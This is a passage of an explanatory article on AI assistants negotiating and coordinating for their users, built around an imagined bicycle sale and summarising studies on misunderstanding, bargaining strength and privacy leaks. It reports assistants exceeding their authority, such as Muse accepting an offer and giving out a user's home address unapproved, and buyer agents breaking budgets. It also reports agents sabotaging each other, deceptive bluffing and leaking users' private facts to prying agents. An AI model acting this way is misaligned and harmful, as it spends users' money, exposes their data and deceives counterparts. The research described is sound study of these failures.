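The assistants now get about 4 sales in 100 wrong instead of 18. The 98 and 80 percent figures are illustrative, not measured. The calculation also assumes that an error in one fact doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and that the read-back is equally likely to catch any error.

Errors in different facts often occur together. If Ana's assistant confuses Ben's advertisement with another one, it may get the price, the frame size and the address all wrong. For a given error rate, this clustering raises the share of sales in which all ten facts are right. If each fact is wrong in 2 percent of sales, that share would be 98 percent if all the errors fell in the same sales, and 80 percent if no two errors ever fell in the same sale. The figure of 82 percent is therefore close to the worst case.

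Independence matters most in the read-back, which works because a second assistant considers the terms afresh. Two copies of one model may think too alike for this to work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents running on the same model began work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

If Ana's and Ben's assistants run on the same model, they are more likely to read "Saturday at six" the same way, which prevents a mismatch between them. But if that shared reading is not what Ben meant, his assistant is also more likely to confirm it. If the read-back catches only 30 percent of errors, the probability of getting all ten facts right is 0.986¹⁰, or about 87 percent, and most of the benefit is lost. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they have different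 histories and often run on different models. Ana's and Ben's assistants also have different notes to check against, which should help even if their models are identical.

### Tests on groups of agents

Most research on misunderstanding between agents concerns groups that share a goal. The best-known classification is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Some failures lie in the system's design, some in checking the finished work, and the rest arise between the agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists several of this last kind: an agent goes ahead without asking for clarification, withholds relevant information, or ignores what another agent has told it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports Cemri and colleagues'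 conclusion that better models alone would not remove all the failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and attributed them less to agents' first mistakes than to the group's failure to repair, verify and agree. This finding fits the case for read-backs. Because the paper covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how many first mistakes agents corrected.

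Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, compare models of different strengths. In one, four agents discussed and voted on a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could draw the right conclusion from them. The groups failed because, as also happens in human groups, agents didn't share the decisive facts or didn't persuade the others with them.

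Another experiment tested the opposite weakness, trusting reports too readily. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four informants, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out who was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62 percent. Anthropic points out that making models more sceptical would help here but hurt in the group decision, where the other agents needed to believe the one with an unfamiliar fact.

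In the experiment most like a meeting of two users' assistants, the agents had no common goal. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though each was just following its own instructions, and they began sabotaging each other's work. Some worked out what was happening and made peace. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Ana's assistant could make a milder version of the same mistake if it took Ben's two-day silence for a bargaining tactic when he was only at work.

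### Agents with different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested personal assistants arranging a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip for groups of 4, 8 or 16 users. One user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Across 25 scenarios, a single assistant working for everyone honoured the request about twice as often as separate assistants, one per user, that could message each other.

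In 94 to 99 percent of the runs that ended in an order or a booking, somebody had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order. But the request had reached the text that this assistant's model was working from in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs, because the assistant could place the order while messages were still unread. The order matched the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the model had it, and 19 to 36 percent of the time when it didn't, so unread messages explain a good part of the failures but far from all of them.

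The assistants also made unsupported claims about people. Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found such claims in 58 percent of the runs with Opus 5 itself and 53 percent of those with Sonnet 5. The researchers didn't check its judgments against human judgments.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases. With no other change, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5 percent of them and Sonnet 5 in 30.3 percent. Letting only one appointed assistant place the order made hardly any difference. Blocking the order until the assistant had read all its messages raised the rates to 73.1 and 62.3 percent. Ordinary software can enforce this rule because it only has to check for unread messages.

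In a second test, the agents of urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic. A run succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another. When all the facts about a patient came in one call, teams of agents running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.8 percent of runs. When the facts came over two to five calls, often through different agents, the teams succeeded in 56.9 percent. A single agent that took all the calls fell only from 96.8 to 92.6 percent. At least for this model, then, the difficulty came more from combining facts across several agents than from following them over several calls.

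Agents sometimes failed even when they had all the facts. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's teams didn't get a timely appointment for a patient whose facts came in pieces, some agent had the complete picture by the end. Adding three instructions, including one to act on information even if it comes through another caller, raised the teams' success rate across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. Much of what looked like misunderstanding therefore happened because the agents hadn't been told what to do with the information they received.

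Shekkizhar and colleagues report that, before filing a contract, the more successful agents in their runs wrote out the terms as they intended to record them, so that the two copies would match line by line. Their findings come largely from automated labels and show which failures occur, not how often. Still, with every model they tried, they found no case in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Writing out the terms can make Ana's record agree with Ben's, but it doesn't verify that the chain is a year old, so someone still has to inspect the chain before any money is paid.

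## How well an assistant bargains for its user

Two assistants that understand each other perfectly still have to settle the price. Ana will pay at most $150 for the bicycle alone, and Ben will accept no less than $100, so they have $50 to divide. Economists call this $50 the surplus. At a price of $120, Ana gets $30 of it, or 60 percent, and Ben gets $20. Many tests of bargaining agents report the share each side gets.

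### What words add to an exchange of numbers

When only the price is open, the assistants could haggle by exchanging only numbers, such as 140, 105, 130, 115 and 120. Conversation cannot increase the $50 they are dividing.

Words help when the deal has several parts and the users value them differently. Suppose Ben could sell the lock on its own for $5, while Ana would otherwise spend $20 on a new one. If the assistants add the lock and raise the price from $120 to $130, Ana gains 150 + 20 − 130 = $40 and Ben gains 130 − 100 − 5 = $25. Both do better than before, and their combined gain rises from $50 to $65. Negotiation researchers call this kind of swap logrolling.

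Somebody has to bring up the lock first, though. In ordinary language, Ben's assistant can mention that he is moving house on Friday, and Ana's can offer to collect the bicycle on Thursday evening instead of paying another $5. Ana's assistant can also explain why it is offering less. If it says "The brake pads are worn and new ones cost $12", Ben's side can check the claim and see how much it might concede, which it couldn't do if the offer were $12 lower with no explanation.

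The same freedom also allows the less pleasant parts of haggling. Ben's assistant can falsely claim that three other people are coming to see the bicycle tonight. Ana's can say that she can't go above $110, or that Ben has taken wonderful care of the bicycle. An assistant that could only send prices could still bluff with a low offer, but it couldn't flatter anyone or invent a rival buyer.

### Project Deal

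Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the fullest account of assistants haggling over real people's belongings. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions.

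The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where software picked them at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Anthropic gave them no negotiation protocol, so they traded in ordinary language. They could not consult their users once trading began, a restriction Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. From more than 500 listed items, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants rated the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

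That market was one of four parallel markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed. Anthropic could therefore compare the prices the same item fetched when different models negotiated.

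One of those items was a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair. An Opus agent sold it for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer, Rowan, for $38. Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In the all-Opus market, this agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend, which most buyers would keep to themselves. The seller's agent asked for $75. Rowan's agent lamented the holes in its boots, pointed out that the tyres and the latch needed work, and offered $55. They agreed on $65, exactly halfway between the two opening figures, so the seller's choice to start at $75 may have affected the price more than the buyer's hard-luck story.

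Across the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are 13 and 12 percent. In the mixed markets, users with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences could be somewhat too large, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

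Users hardly noticed any of this. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but with so few people the survey could also have missed a moderate preference. Ana would find it harder to notice than they did, because she will see only one price, while Anthropic showed its participants the results of all four markets.

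Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more for what they sold, but nearly all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. Buyers who did so paid no less than others. The agents did follow their instructions, as the cowboy example shows, so a few words about style probably don't make a model a better negotiator.

They were also working from very little information, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

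### Project Swap

Anthropic examined that lack of information in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (published September 2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could measure how well each agent knew its user's taste.

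The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically put about 27 of them in the right order, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. This is a modest improvement, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short chat. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their users.

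This matters because skill at haggling can't make up for a wrong idea of what the user wants. If Ana's assistant believes she cares about the lights when she needs the lock, it may bargain hard for the lights, get them, and report a success. Ana's assistant would know more than Anthropic's agents did, since it can read her email and its notes on past errands. But asking her about this particular bicycle for five minutes might be more useful than either.

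Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"; Colliander, 2026) reports the results for the 201 employees who took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were told to make sure everyone got a book they liked as well. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by six times as much.

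### Friendly agents and forceful ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions can matter a good deal, whereas both of Anthropic's experiments suggest that they matter little. The researchers ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, tested them in practice rounds and revised them. Every agent met every other agent twice in each of several scenarios, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair.

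GPT-4.5, a language model, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and attentive to the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own case), so an agent could be high in both. Warm agents earned more for themselves across all their negotiations, created more joint value in the contracts, and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents also captured more value in the sale of the chair.

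Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned more points overall than cold ones because they reached more deals. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agents earned fewer points. Suppose a warm assistant closes 95 of 100 bicycle sales and gains $25 on each, while a cold one closes only 75 but gains $30 on each. The warm assistant averages $23.75 per attempt and the cold one $22.50.

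MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to gain anything. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport first and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well on every measure, so a warm agent in this study wasn't necessarily a generous one. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Another strong entry tricked its counterparts into revealing their limits.

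The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so the results show only an association. People who write friendly instructions may also write better ones in other ways. The researchers used AI to rate counterparts' satisfaction, and those ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.58). The agents also had no memory of earlier encounters with the same counterpart. Warmth might help even more when two friends' assistants deal with each other every week.

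Vaccaro's findings may differ from Anthropic's because the participants in Vaccaro's study put in more effort. They wrote detailed strategies, tested them and competed for prizes, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. Ana will probably do no more than mention a style, which leaves the strategy to the company that makes her assistant.

### Breaking the budget and settling too early

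An agent can bargain charmingly and still spend too much. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell real products, from electronics to houses, with prices taken from the market. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price it could and to refuse anything above its budget.

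Some buyers' agents went over budget or offered more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents agreed to prices below cost. Others got stuck in long exchanges without reaching a deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. It agreed to pay $900, which was below the normal price but $400 over budget.

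The test deliberately included impossible budgets, down to 80 percent of the wholesale cost, where the right response was to walk away. A second model decided from the conversation whether the buyer had accepted, and it could have mistaken a friendly reply for a yes. Even so, ordinary software is a safer way to enforce a spending limit than a language model, because it can block the payment.

A limit of that kind doesn't help with another weakness reported in the same study. Buyers with generous budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they too had instructions to get the lowest price. Ana could respond by falsely telling her assistant that her limit is $130. It might then bargain harder, but it would turn down the bicycle at $135, a price she would gladly have paid. She would lose the purchase whenever Ben's real limit was between $130 and her own.

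### First replies, pictures and cars

Ana's option of buying a different bicycle also gives her bargaining strength, but only if her assistant compares the sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of many businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The agents could search, send free text and structured order proposals, and pay.

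The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search gave them ideal results, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. The proposals were already structured, so putting offers into fields does not remove this bias. Ana's assistant could avoid it by waiting until a set hour and then comparing all the offers together.

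Researchers at Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, tested how agents persuade each other. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, December 2026) reported on simulated car sales in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated ten terms, including the price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Ordinary language should have suited these negotiations, because the agents could offer concessions on some terms in exchange for others.

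When given information about the other side's priorities, the agents identified what the other side cared about with more than 70 percent accuracy, but they used that knowledge poorly. Sellers gave away the buyer's preferred model, colour and interior, while the final price moved by less than $1,000. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers who didn't, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 22 percent. An assistant that learns Ana needs a lock may give it to her for nothing, where a good negotiator would ask for $10 in return.

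Venkit and colleagues also tested persuasion with pictures. A seller's agent tried to get a buyer's agent to switch from its first choice, for instance from a BMW to a Tesla, using text alone, text with a description of an image, or the image itself. In sales scenarios, images made the persuasion about 17 percent more effective. In separate simulations of a social network, agents acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2 percent of messages, though other checks showed that their choices had shifted. Ana could therefore read the whole transcript of such an exchange and not find where her assistant dropped her preference.

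Salesforce has an interest in persuading businesses that their agents need commercial guardrails. But the finding that helpful agents lose money for sellers is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on those agents.

### Whether a stronger model gets a better price

Project Deal and Project Swap compared models from a single company. Other tests cover more models, and most also show that the choice of model matters. In *PieArena*, a set of business-school negotiation cases, the best agents performed at the level of MBA students, according to the paper's title. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated shop for a year and bargained with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 percent of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 percent. If those shares carried over to the bicycle, the better model would save Ana about $11 more. In the shop simulation, results varied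 about four times as much between models as between types of supplier.

Every model reached a deal in at least 96 percent of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. The models differed in the terms they agreed to, which are harder for a user to judge than whether there was a deal.

Models also differ in how they bargain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, as a seller, opened at about three times its own cost, while the others opened at around twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash made large concessions as a buyer, settled quickly and got only 24 percent of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and got 73 percent, but closed the smallest share of deals of any seller. These models date from 2025, and their successors may bargain differently.

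*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the most interesting exception. In simulated negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, the small, older GPT-4o-mini earned its user an expected $2,782, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2, even though 12 percent of GPT-4o-mini's deals were irrational and 15 percent of its negotiations failed. GPT-5.2's deals were more sensible, but they split the gains more evenly, which left more for the supplier. A very capable assistant may therefore agree to a fair split that Ana did not ask for.

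Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as a weak seller, the best and worst buyers got discounts 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally. The difference may be because Zhu's sellers knew their costs and the buyers didn't, so a capable seller had more information to use. Much of the commerce that personal assistants are likely to handle will resemble Zhu's setting, with a shop that knows its costs and negotiates thousands of times a month.

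Losing a few dollars on a bicycle is a small harm, but the same people could lose a little on every purchase, rental and pay negotiation without ever finding out. Colliander reports that Vaccaro also sees a possible benefit, because a good model could bargain for people who have never been able to afford a representative. Whether the gap narrows or widens depends on who gets the strongest agents. If assistants are free or cheap and run on good models, a tenant facing a professional landlord may gain more than anyone.

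### A fixed procedure instead of a conversation

Ana and Ben could avoid much of this by not letting their assistants discuss the price. In the simplest procedure, the seller names one price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) describes this as a two-stage game. The buyer's decision is easy, because she can accept any price that is no more than the bicycle is worth to her, but the seller has to guess what she will accept.

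Suppose Ben thinks a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $180. A price of *p* dollars then sells with probability (180 − *p*)/80 and gains him *p* − 100, so his expected gain is

(*p* − 100)(180 − *p*)/80.

This is highest at *p* = 140, also his advertised price. Ana accepts and gains $10. She can't be talked up to $148, but Ben can't be talked down either. Half of the buyers he imagined would refuse this price, even though the bicycle was worth more to them than to him.

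A sealed bid treats the two sides more equally. Each assistant sends one number to a neutral program. If Ana's bid is at least as high as Ben's ask, the sale price is halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale. If both sent their true limits, $150 and $100, the price would be $125. But if Ana bid $130 instead, she would save $10, so she has a reason to bid below her limit, and Ben has a similar reason to ask for more than his.

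The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far each side should go. If each limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, there is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own:

- Ana bids two-thirds of her limit plus $16.67.
- Ben asks two-thirds of his limit plus $50.

With limits of $150 and $100, both formulas give $116.67, so the sale just goes through. Under these strategies, a sale happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's. If Ana's limit were $149, she would not get the bicycle, although a deal would have left both better off.

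Conversation doesn't get around this problem in principle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade of this kind if taking part is voluntary, no outsider adds money, and each side knows only its own limit and acts in its own interest. Their proof covers haggling in English as well as sealed bids. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules from floor traders to AI agents, Aldridge (2026) similarly concludes that technology shifts the cost of such impossibility results but doesn't remove them.

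A sealed bid protects Ana from flattery, invented rivals and pictures, provided her assistant chooses the number before it encounters them. Software can check the number against her limit. A stronger model may still have some advantage, because it may be better at judging how far below her limit to bid. If Ben has several buyers, a second-price auction can remove that advantage too. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so Ana's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Her best bid is therefore her full limit of $150, which even the weakest assistant on the market could submit.

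An assistant that can only state a single number can't offer $10 more for the lock. *Avoidable Costs and Market Design* (Goeree, Lindsay and Del Pozo, 2026) studies a business version of this problem. An airline has to pay for fuel and crew before it can carry any passengers, so it may want to sell a hundred seats or none. It can't say so in ordinary markets, where traders make one deal at a time. In laboratory markets of this kind, sellers lost money and worthwhile trades didn't happen. Results improved a great deal when traders could submit a schedule with different prices for different quantities.

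So a form can express a trade across issues if its designers expect one. Ana could send four prices: for the bicycle alone, with the lock, with the lights, and with both. But ten yes-or-no items would need 1,024 prices, and no form would have asked whether Ben was moving house on Friday. The bicycle's quality is another difficulty. Durvasula and Roughgarden study markets in which one side knows something that affects what the item is worth to the other, as Ben may know about the chain. A low price can then put buyers off, because they wonder what is wrong. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that under fairly broad conditions such markets still achieve at least a fixed fraction of the possible gains, but some of the gains are still lost.

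Ana and Ben would probably do best to use both methods. Their assistants can talk first, to find out about the chain, the lock and Friday, and to list the packages worth pricing. They can then send sealed prices for those packages. Nobody would have to design a form for used bicycles in advance, and no compliment about the paintwork could change the result after Ana's assistant had fixed its bids, although the earlier talk could still influence those bids.

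### How hard an assistant should push

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result assumes that each side says whatever serves it best. Two assistants that reliably told the truth about their users' limits could find every worthwhile trade and set the price halfway between those limits. But if Ana's assistant were honest and Ben's were not, Ben's could take nearly the whole $50. An assistant's maker therefore has to decide how far the assistant should go for its user and what it owes the person on the other side.

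Anthropic consulted law firms on how they press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, according to Colliander's account of an October 2026 *Financial Times* report. The newspaper's sources said the company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. One idea was to have the user sign a document setting out the agent's task. Anthropic declined to comment.

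Lawyers have had to draw a line between bluffing and lying. In the United States, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side. According to the commentary on the rules, negotiators don't ordinarily treat a remark about what price a client would accept as a statement of material fact. By this standard, Ana's assistant could probably write that she won't go above $110 even if she would, but Ben's could not invent a buyer who has offered $135 or say that the chain is new when it isn't.

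Letting assistants bluff about their users' limits, as lawyers do for clients, may be too permissive. A lawyer bluffs in a few dozen negotiations a year, but a popular assistant could do it millions of times, and people would soon learn to ignore what it said about limits. Its maker could instead forbid it to state a false limit but let it keep the real one private. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that friendly agents do well by closing more deals, saying "I'd like to offer $110" instead of stating a false limit would cost the user very little.

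Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with licensed human representatives. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Given the 61 percent result in Project Swap, the test of understanding seems more urgent.

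A law firm normally can't represent both the buyer and the seller in a dispute over price unless both agree, because it can't fight for each against the other. In Project Deal, though, Claude represented everybody. If Ana and Ben both use Instinct, one company will write the negotiating strategy for both sides of the sale, and if it makes its assistants friendlier or tougher, it will change how thousands of strangers divide their money.

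## What an assistant tells the other side

If Ben's assistant learns that Ana would pay $150, Ben's side will have little reason to accept $120, however well her assistant bargains. Her assistant also holds other private facts, and revealing some of them could cost her more than the $30 difference.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that within a day a stranger turned up outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the stranger's offer, given out Robb's home address for the pickup, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived. Robb and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

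Muse would probably have had to share the address eventually, since the buyer had to collect the keyboard somewhere. An assistant that deals with other people has to tell them some things, and the hard part is deciding what to tell whom, and when.

### Questions that no form would ask

If the two assistants could exchange only a form with boxes for the price, the lock and the collection time, Ana's assistant might still fill in a box wrongly, but Ben's could not ask where she works or whether she is about to go on holiday. In ordinary language, Ben's assistant can ask both questions, and Ana's probably knows the answers.

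Assistants have access to a lot of information about their users. Bhatia gave Instinct access to a Gmail account, then came across reports that disconnecting the account does not delete the emails Instinct has already stored. Bhatia explains that users have to request deletion separately. Instinct can also capture screen recordings and keyboard input, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, and some users reported that it kept and summarised their emails after they withdrew its access. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company does not sell users' information, but that promise doesn't cover what one user's assistant may tell another's.

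Forms can also require too much information. If a form requires a date of birth, Ana's assistant has to supply one or give up, whereas in conversation it could ask why Ben needs to know. But everybody gets the same questions on a form, so Ana or a regulator can read them in advance and object. In conversation, Ben's assistant can make up a question for Ana alone and give a good reason for asking it.

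One user had Instinct ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and joked about never having to talk to the family again. The request might be harmless between siblings who already share an account, but it would be theft if it came from a stranger. The user didn't say whether the sister had approved the request.

Hylak gives two questions that are harder for software to tell apart. His roommate's agent should be able to ask his agent whether he recently bought dish soap through DoorDash, a delivery service, but not what the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought is. His agent needs permission to read his list of orders to answer either question, so software that controls only access to the list must allow both questions or neither.

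### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may share a patient's information with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. On her view, privacy is not the same as secrecy, and no fact is private or public in itself.

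To judge whether a particular disclosure is proper, one has to know five things about it. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, apply them to AI agents, and in the bicycle sale they would be:

- **Sender:** Ana's assistant.
- **Recipient:** Ben's assistant, and through it Ben.
- **Subject:** the person the information is about. This is usually Ana, but it could be the friend to whom she wrote about the bicycle.
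- **Type of information:** a price, an address, a diagnosis.
- **Conditions of transfer:** for instance, that the recipient keeps the information confidential or reveals the same about itself.

Scheduling is the easiest case. Ana's assistant needs to tell Ben's that she can come on Saturday at ten, but it doesn't need to say that she is free because she cancelled a therapy session.

Ana may be willing to share her budget with her bank or her sister but not with Ben, the person she is haggling with, even though the information is the same. She might still agree to reveal her limit to a neutral program if Ben had to reveal his at the same time.

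Whether an assistant should share an address depends mostly on the conditions. Ana is collecting the bicycle, so Ben does not need her address. She needs his, but should get it only after they have agreed on the sale and he has confirmed that he will be at home. Robb's home address was a normal thing to give a buyer who was coming to collect, but Muse was wrong to give it without his approval and without telling him that anyone was coming.

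The theory gives an assistant's maker questions to ask, but people will sometimes answer them differently. Specialists checked one study's labels for which facts suited which workplace tasks and agreed with 86.5 percent of them. Even a perfect assistant would therefore sometimes displease someone.

### Silence, and what harmless answers add up to

Ana's assistant could avoid every leak by refusing every question, but then she wouldn't get a bicycle. Answering only questions that seem harmless can still leak information. Suppose the assistant mentions that Ana must collect the bicycle before Thursday, that she lives alone and will need help lifting it, and that Mill Lane is just round the corner from her. Each remark helps to arrange the collection, but together they suggest that a house near Mill Lane will be empty from Thursday.

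An assistant can reveal its user's spending limit by answering yes-or-no questions, even if it never states the number. Suppose Ben is selling something to Ana, and his assistant knows only that her limit is somewhere from $105 to $200, which leaves 96 possible whole-dollar amounts. If her assistant truthfully answers whether she would pay a given price, each answer can halve the range. Seven questions are enough to find her limit, because 2⁷ = 128. Her assistant can protect her limit by responding only to firm offers. A yes then closes the sale at that price, so Ben's assistant can't keep asking.

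Wang and Jiang (2026) found in *AgentSocialBench* that agents given detailed privacy instructions largely stopped stating private facts outright, but still often shared facts that together revealed a private one. To avoid this, an assistant has to work out what the other side could conclude from everything it has heard so far.

### How much assistants leak in tests

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests assistants against a counterpart that asks for too much. Its 12 invented users want to plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance, and each has emails, medical records and financial documents. Each user's assistant deals with a service provider's agent that can help but also tries to extract private facts, giving a plausible reason for every request. The test contains 611 such attempts. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same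 test, the provider's agent gives up on a request after a few turns if the assistant resists.

These are the results for travel planning:

| Model | Attempts that extracted the private fact | Parts of the travel plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
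| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more. The table broadly supports this, but the two are only loosely linked. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the least, yet it completed more of the plan than two models that leaked more, so models did not always have to leak more to get more done.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the most trouble with facts that the provider needed only in a general form. An estate agent, for example, should hear that a buyer wants a guest room for family visits, but not that his wife's parents come every month from Vancouver. In the home-buying and insurance tests, 91 to 94 percent of attempts to get the private details succeeded. Even when the fact had nothing to do with the task, 58 to 72 percent of attempts succeeded.

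*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 negotiations in which no agent was told to pry. In each, three to seven agents had to agree on something, such as a plan to connect wind and solar power to the grid, and each agent had private information that affected its goals. The agents had a list of what to keep secret and the penalty for revealing it in one version, and had to judge for themselves in the other. Counting hints as well as plain statements, GPT-5 leaked 25.0 percent of its private facts with the list and 35.1 percent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7 percent with it and 56.0 percent without.

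The agents also rarely reached agreement. Groups running on GPT-4 agreed most often, but their members all accepted the same proposal within ten rounds in only 13.5 percent of negotiations without the list and 9.2 percent with it. Groups running on Llama 4 Maverick leaked only about a third of their secrets, but they never reached an agreement, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that the model hardly took part.

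GPT-5 therefore leaked the most in one test and the least in the other. The most likely reason is the relationship between the agents. In ConVerse the other side appears to be helping, so a cooperative assistant answers its questions, while in MAGPIE the agents have different goals, which gives each one a reason to be careful. Wang and Jiang's results fit this explanation. Across their eight models, agents competing with each other, such as for a job, gave away 8 to 10 percent of their own users' private facts, compared with 16 to 30 percent in group chats. If that pattern holds for personal assistants, Ana's assistant may protect her budget from Ben better than it protects her medical appointments from a friend's assistant.

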